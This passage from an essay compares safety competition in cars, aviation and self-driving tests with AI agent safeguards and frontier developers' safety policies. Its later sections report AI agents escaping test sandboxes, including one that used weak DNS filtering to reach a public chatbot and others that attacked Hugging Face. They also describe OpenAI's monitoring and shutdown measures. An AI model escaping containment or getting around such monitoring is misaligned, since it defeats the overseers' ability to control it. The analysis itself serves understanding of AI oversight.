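The institute's ratings have changed how companies design cars. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, and only three scored "good" or "acceptable". Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for that rating. Some carmakers had mainly improved the side that the institute tested.

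This is good evidence about design but weaker evidence about sales. A carmaker may redesign a car to avoid a bad rating, even if few buyers would have read it. Restaurant hygiene grades are more direct evidence that ratings can change what people buy.

Laws played a large part in the spread of seat belts. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, so after that they gave no carmaker an advantage. Still, only about 14% of American drivers wore them in 1984, when New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to buckle up. By 1987, when more than half the states had such laws, about 42% did. Publicity campaigns probably helped too, but belt use had stayed low for 16 years after the federal requirement, then tripled in the three years after New York passed its law.

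Airbags are a more mixed case. GM offered them as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require protection that worked without any action by the driver, either an airbag or an automatic belt. Many carmakers chose airbags because buyers had come to prefer them, and most new cars had them before Congress's airbag requirement took full effect for the 1998 models. Carmakers also installed airbags early in anticipation of that requirement, so the effects of regulation and demand can't be separated exactly.

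### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, begins with Boeing's competition with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched a plane with new engines, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

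The resulting 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another faulty reading set it off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

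Boeing intended every 737 MAX to alert its pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the software showed the alert only on planes with an optional dial displaying the angle, which fewer than 20% of them had.

The link between the alert and the display was a software error, though people sometimes describe the alert as a safety feature that Boeing sold separately. Boeing had first told its supplier to link the two, then told it not to. In July 2015, the supplier accidentally restored the link while fixing a different problem with the alert. Boeing tested the software that month and missed the mistake.

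Boeing's later conduct was worse. It discovered the error in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as working, so even a careful reader at the airline would have believed it had the protection.

The missing alert probably mattered less than many people think. Neither the alert nor the optional display could have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, because neither controlled it. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), didn't consider the alert critical to safety. But the investigators call its absence one of three missed chances to find the faulty sensor before the Lion Air crash. Pilots who flew the same plane with that sensor the day before struggled with MCAS but landed safely. A working alert might have led them,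 and then the mechanics, to the fault.

The Ethiopian plane had no known problems before its last flight. Its sensor failed after takeoff, and the plane crashed about six minutes into the flight, so the alert couldn't have led to a repair, though it might have helped the pilots understand what was happening. The more serious fault was the design of MCAS. The failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes, according to a fact sheet on a bill to reform aircraft certification (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

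Competition helps explain why Boeing adapted an old plane, and probably why it tried to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It doesn't explain the error in the alert, which saved Boeing nothing. Postponing the repair was closer to cutting safety, since Boeing avoided an earlier update and the embarrassment of telling its customers about the error.

The 737 MAX had to meet a legal minimum, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that it had. But the FAA delegates some of its work to employees of the companies it regulates, and one of these employees at Boeing agreed to postpone the repair. SOC 2 audits have a similar weakness.

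In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it more than $18 billion. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put its losses at "billions of dollars" that September. Boeing's estimate is over twice the $7 billion it might have saved by not designing a new plane, although a new plane could have had faults too. The stock market was slow to anticipate the cost. Boeing's share price rose from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second.

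Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, so it could afford to be careful and was far from judgment-proof. As with Binance, having a lot to lose wasn't enough to prevent the loss. Boeing has since changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It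 recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed to leave such situations to the human operator. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which might have saved the pedestrian but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

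The technical obstacles were solvable. Nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. Keeping Volvo's braking on would have meant some engineering work and perhaps some delay.

Uber had also removed the second operator. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in Tempe was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Uber had a camera pointing at her but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's own actions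 as contributing factors.

These figures are a reason for caution about relying on human approval of an agent's work. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and in the last quarter of 2017 she had received an award for her performance. A clerk with a good record who approves an agent's refunds may be just as inattentive by the three-hundredth, and recordings won't help detect this unless someone watches them.

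The NTSB didn't examine whether competition led Uber to make these choices. Testing more cars with the same staff fits the race argument, but a company without rivals would also want cheaper tests. The victim wasn't a customer, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the previous November, so no customer could have demanded a second operator. Such a death can also hurt careful rivals if the public blames self-driving cars in general. Trout treats shared reputation as a collective action problem, because a company that cuts a precaution keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

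Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. When tests resumed in Pittsburgh that December, each car again had two operators, Volvo's braking stayed on, and a camera alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited the tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and created a separate safety department.

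The rules changed less than Uber did. By November 2019, Arizona still didn't review the safety of self-driving tests before they began, and developers could choose whether to send the federal government a safety report. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When a company relies on one person to catch its system's mistakes, that person may also take much of the blame.

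### How far the comparisons apply to agents

A seat belt protects the person who buys it, much as a limit check on an agent's refunds protects the shop. If buyers undervalued seat belts, shops may undervalue such checks too. The comparison works poorly for controls that protect outsiders. Someone whose address an agent leaks is more like the Tempe pedestrian than the seat belt buyer.

Crash ratings work partly because a car's design stays much the same for several years. A vendor that updates its agent weekly releases about 13 versions between quarterly tests, and a good result for one version may not apply to the others. An update can also quietly disable a protection, as happened with the 737 MAX when the supplier broke the alert while fixing something else. Agent vendors run this risk with every update, so they need to retest their existing controls each time, including those they didn't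 mean to change.

Insurers worry that an agent can fail many customers at once, whereas a badly made seat belt hurts people one crash at a time. If 500 shops each handle 100,000 refunds a year and an update causes errors in 1% of them, about 1,370 customers a day get the wrong refund. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison, because the whole fleet had the same flaw. But agent vendors can often withdraw a bad update within hours, while American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

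The other large difference is that deployers configure agents. Two cars of the same model have the same seat belts, but one shop may cap refunds at $200 while another using the same agent sets no cap. Volvo supplied Uber with a car that had emergency braking, and Uber ran it with that feature off. Outsiders would learn little from a vendor's safety rating about a shop that had switched off half the controls. The vendor could make some controls impossible to switch off, though some customers would object, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic's limits.

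Agents also have no equivalent of an official crash investigation. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX, and the NTSB had second-by-second data from the Uber car. Without the 737 MAX records, the public might still believe that Boeing had simply sold a vital warning as an extra. After an accident with an agent, the vendor and the shop usually hold the evidence, and neither has to publish it.

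The table adds restaurant grades, oil producers' bonds and SOC 2 reports for comparison.

| Case | Could buyers see the safety? | Who got hurt when it failed? | How fast could rivals copy it? | Did a law or insurer set a minimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1956 | They could see the belt but not its strength | Drivers and passengers | Within months, sometimes with weak belts | No | It attracted a minority of buyers, and Ford stopped promoting it |
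| Volvo's belt | Yes | Drivers and passengers | At once, because the patent was free | Later, by law | It spread slowly, then became an entry requirement |
| Crash ratings | Yes, for the crashes tested | Mostly drivers and passengers | Within a few years, by redesigning cars | Yes, by law, and insurers' ratings ask for more | Cars became safer, mainly in the crashes tested |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Passengers and crew | It was not a selling point | Yes, but the regulator relied on Boeing's staff | Two crashes and losses of billions of dollars |
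| Uber test car | There were no buyers | A pedestrian | It was not a selling point | Hardly any | Uber restored the protections after a death |
| Restaurant grades | Yes, once displayed | Diners | Within months | Yes, by inspection | Restaurants with an A earned more, but the effect on illness is uncertain |
| Texas oil bonds | Customers had no reason to look | Landowners and the public | It was not a selling point | Yes, by law, with insurers setting the price | Many of the worst producers left |
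| SOC 2 | They could see the report but little of the work behind it | Customers and the people in their data | Within months | No, but large buyers insist on it | It became an entry requirement of uneven quality |

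## What competition has done to agent safeguards so far

A company's statements about safety are weak evidence of what it does. Boeing, for example, gave an airline a manual that described a broken alert as working. AI companies' conduct is partly visible in the safeguards in the agents they sell and in the controls on models they are still developing. Customers can ask for better safeguards in an agent they buy, but they rarely see a developer's internal controls, and outsiders may bear most of the harm if those controls fail.

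### What vendors publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent in public documents, websites and demos, then gave the vendors four weeks to correct the results. Eight of the facts concerned safety, testing and effects on society, and the researchers found no information on these in 135 of 240 cases (56%).

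| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only on its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| Published scores on capability tests | 9 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the other agents, a buyer could at best read a report on the underlying model, which does not cover the permissions and checks the vendor adds.

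The researchers ran no tests of their own and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so agents without a published report may still have been tested. HubSpot, for example, says that an outside firm tried to break into its agent platform, but it doesn't publish the method or the results, so buyers can't reward it for any good results.

Twenty-five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard such as SOC 2. But 66% of the safety facts were missing for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat agents. Competition for large customers seems to have led more vendors to get the certificates those customers ask about, but not to publish much about how their agents behave.

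The differences between vendors don't fit a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft compete as hard as any other vendor, yet they published the most about safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight points, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot had it on one. Large developers also have more staff and attract more attention from regulators, and either factor could outweigh the pressure from rivals.

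### Replacing human approval

Human approval is the safeguard vendors have the most reason to cut, because customers notice the delay every time an agent asks for it. Staufer and colleagues found that approval requirements vary widely. Some coding agents ask before they edit a file or run a command, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet and the Browser Use agent give users no easy way to step in until the task is finished. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default, but agents can run without it when they start automatically, for example after a change to a customer's record.

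The Index covers a single date, so it can't show how many vendors have stopped requiring approval. VentureBeat's August survey of how much autonomy firms give their agents is better evidence that many customers accept the trade-off of letting agents act without approval.

Vendors offer several substitutes for approval. Eight of the 30 agents limit what their tools can do, seven have defences against instructions hidden in web pages or messages, and nine run in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting other systems. But seven of the 13 business platforms document no sandbox and leave customers to set up protections, so a customer who turns off approval and doesn't set them up is left without approval or a substitute for it.

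Whether the substitutes are as safe depends partly on how well people were doing the job before. Suppose a clerk must approve 1,000 refunds a day, ten of which are wrong. At 20 seconds each, this takes about five and a half hours. An attentive clerk catches nine errors, and one who has stopped reading catches three. An automatic check that catches seven would let through two more errors a day than the attentive clerk, but four fewer than the inattentive one. Replacing the inattentive clerk with the check would make the agent safer and save the shop most of a clerk's wages.

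We would need error rates from the same product before and after the change to tell which case is typical. Buyers mostly can't make that comparison because 25 of the 30 agents have no published safety results.

If a shop replaces a clerk's review with a check that compares each refund with the price, it could truthfully report fewer wrong refunds while outsiders lose some of their protection. The check won't detect a gift recipient's address in the agent's reply, which a clerk reading the reply might have noticed.

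### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies are more explicit about competition. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, but top management can reject their advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

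The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The case for this clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent little crime. The case is much weaker for accidents. If a rival's agent escapes from a test, that doesn't make an escape by OpenAI's agent any less harmful, so total risk is higher if both companies relax their safeguards.

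The condition about staying stronger limits how far standards can fall. Two developers that both followed it couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to remain the more careful one. But a third developer without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

Anthropic has also made its safety promises depend more on what others do. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to lead a race to the top, but it defended the change with the race-to-the-bottom argument that if careful developers stop by themselves, the least careful ones set the pace.

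Meanwhile, safety policies have become more common. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Legal requirements may explain some of the later activity. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. Companies can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty when a rival behaves badly.

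### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the company's framework required. OpenAI's rivals were still competing with it at the time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. A few weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

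OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

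OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Better engineering may reduce the computing power needed, as it did for Anthropic's output filters.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that an agent in a training sandbox exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the run involved. ChatGPT kept working, so customers had little reason to notice. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed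 US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, turned some of these measures into standing rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem, which in September took up to 15 minutes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes what may be a more important change, an automatic stop that halts a job without waiting for a reviewer if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

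These measures count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which a developer can't delay at all. But the two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and they came after public incidents, when lawmakers were already demanding a slowdown. Uber also restored its safeguards after a death. A few weeks' delay under public pressure is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a year's delay to fix a danger nobody else knew about.

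Anthropic's response is also hard to interpret. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to slow down, but that by 25 September both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing their reinforcement learning. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example, as the race-to-the-top theory predicts, but it had also discovered escapes by its own agents, which would have been reason enough.

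Before these incidents, some internal controls were missing. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a similar complaint about the industry from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say developers have often not deployed safeguards internally. But developers sometimes leave safeguards out for reasons other than saving time or money. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company deliberately reduced its models' safeguards in the tests before the Hugging Face attack to measure the models' full hacking ability. In that case, the failure was in the containment around the models.

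### What rivals mustn't see

Competition has had a clearer effect on what outsiders can check. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

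That is a legitimate reason, and it may be good for safety if it slows the race. But readers must then take METR's judgment largely on trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR and three other organisations will examine its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic plans something similar and, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, promises evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Better access helps the evaluators, but the public will benefit less if the companies can remove the most useful evidence.

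### Attempts to agree on limits

Companies that would slow down only if their rivals did could try to agree to slow down together. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's illustrative model, making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs still race.

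In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on the models themselves. Developers would each adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

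On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and say the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

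In its 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published its own figures and offered to collaborate. But it objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Because perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning begins, a developer could stop just short of the limit and then make its model much more capable. A limit based only on perplexity could therefore encourage reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had paused in August because it thought the work too risky to continue.

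Even with a better measure, checking would still be a problem. In the two-vendor game, a vendor that quietly cut its monitoring staff could keep profiting until its rival noticed, and an unreleased model is even easier to hide than a staff cut. Cotra adds that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

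### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown a few days earlier, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call (Millar, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, 2026).

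American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A company may slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's slowdown. The subscribers therefore have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. OpenAI's pauses carry little legal risk because it decided on them alone. A binding promise among rivals would be much riskier, yet careful developers need one if the race argument is right.

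Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between vendors. In the two-vendor game, vendors in a race to the bottom would each earn 2 more by agreeing to provide oversight, while vendors facing an entry requirement would each earn 6 more by agreeing to drop it. Vendors could describe either agreement as responsible. A sincere agreement can also hurt customers. If a better model would be worth $5 a month more to a subscriber, a three-month delay costs that subscriber $15, even if it protects everyone else.

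An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers could argue that a narrow technical standard is different from a ban on bidding, and courts often allow such standards. An agreed limit on a product's capabilities is harder to defend this way.

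Anthropic's chief executive has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. A law that set the limits directly would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. But President Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

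### Did competition cause the cuts?

A vendor with no rivals might also remove human approval. Suppose approval costs customers $50,000 a year in clerks' time and prevents $20,000 in wrong refunds. Customers would pay more for an agent without it, so even a monopolist would drop it. If approval instead prevented $80,000 in wrong refunds, and the vendor dropped it because hurried managers kept choosing a faster rival, competition would be to blame. An outsider would see the same change to the product in both cases.

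A researcher could separate them by comparing similar vendors before and after a close rival entered some of their markets but not others, much as Boomhower compared Texas oil producers that had to get bonds at different times. The Agent Index doesn't allow this comparison, because it covers one date and its 2024 predecessor chose agents by different criteria.

The best evidence so far is how the companies explain OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's revised policy and the cuts to METR's report. The explanations all refer to other developers. They show that rivals affect what these companies promise and reveal, but they don't show how much safer the companies would be without rivals. OpenAI's clause could eventually provide clearer evidence, because if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard in response to a rival, it would have to announce that it was doing so.

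The antitrust suit might produce evidence sooner. If it reaches discovery, the subscribers' lawyers will search internal documents for signs that the companies agreed to slow down. Those documents could also show that an executive dropped a safeguard to keep up with a competitor.
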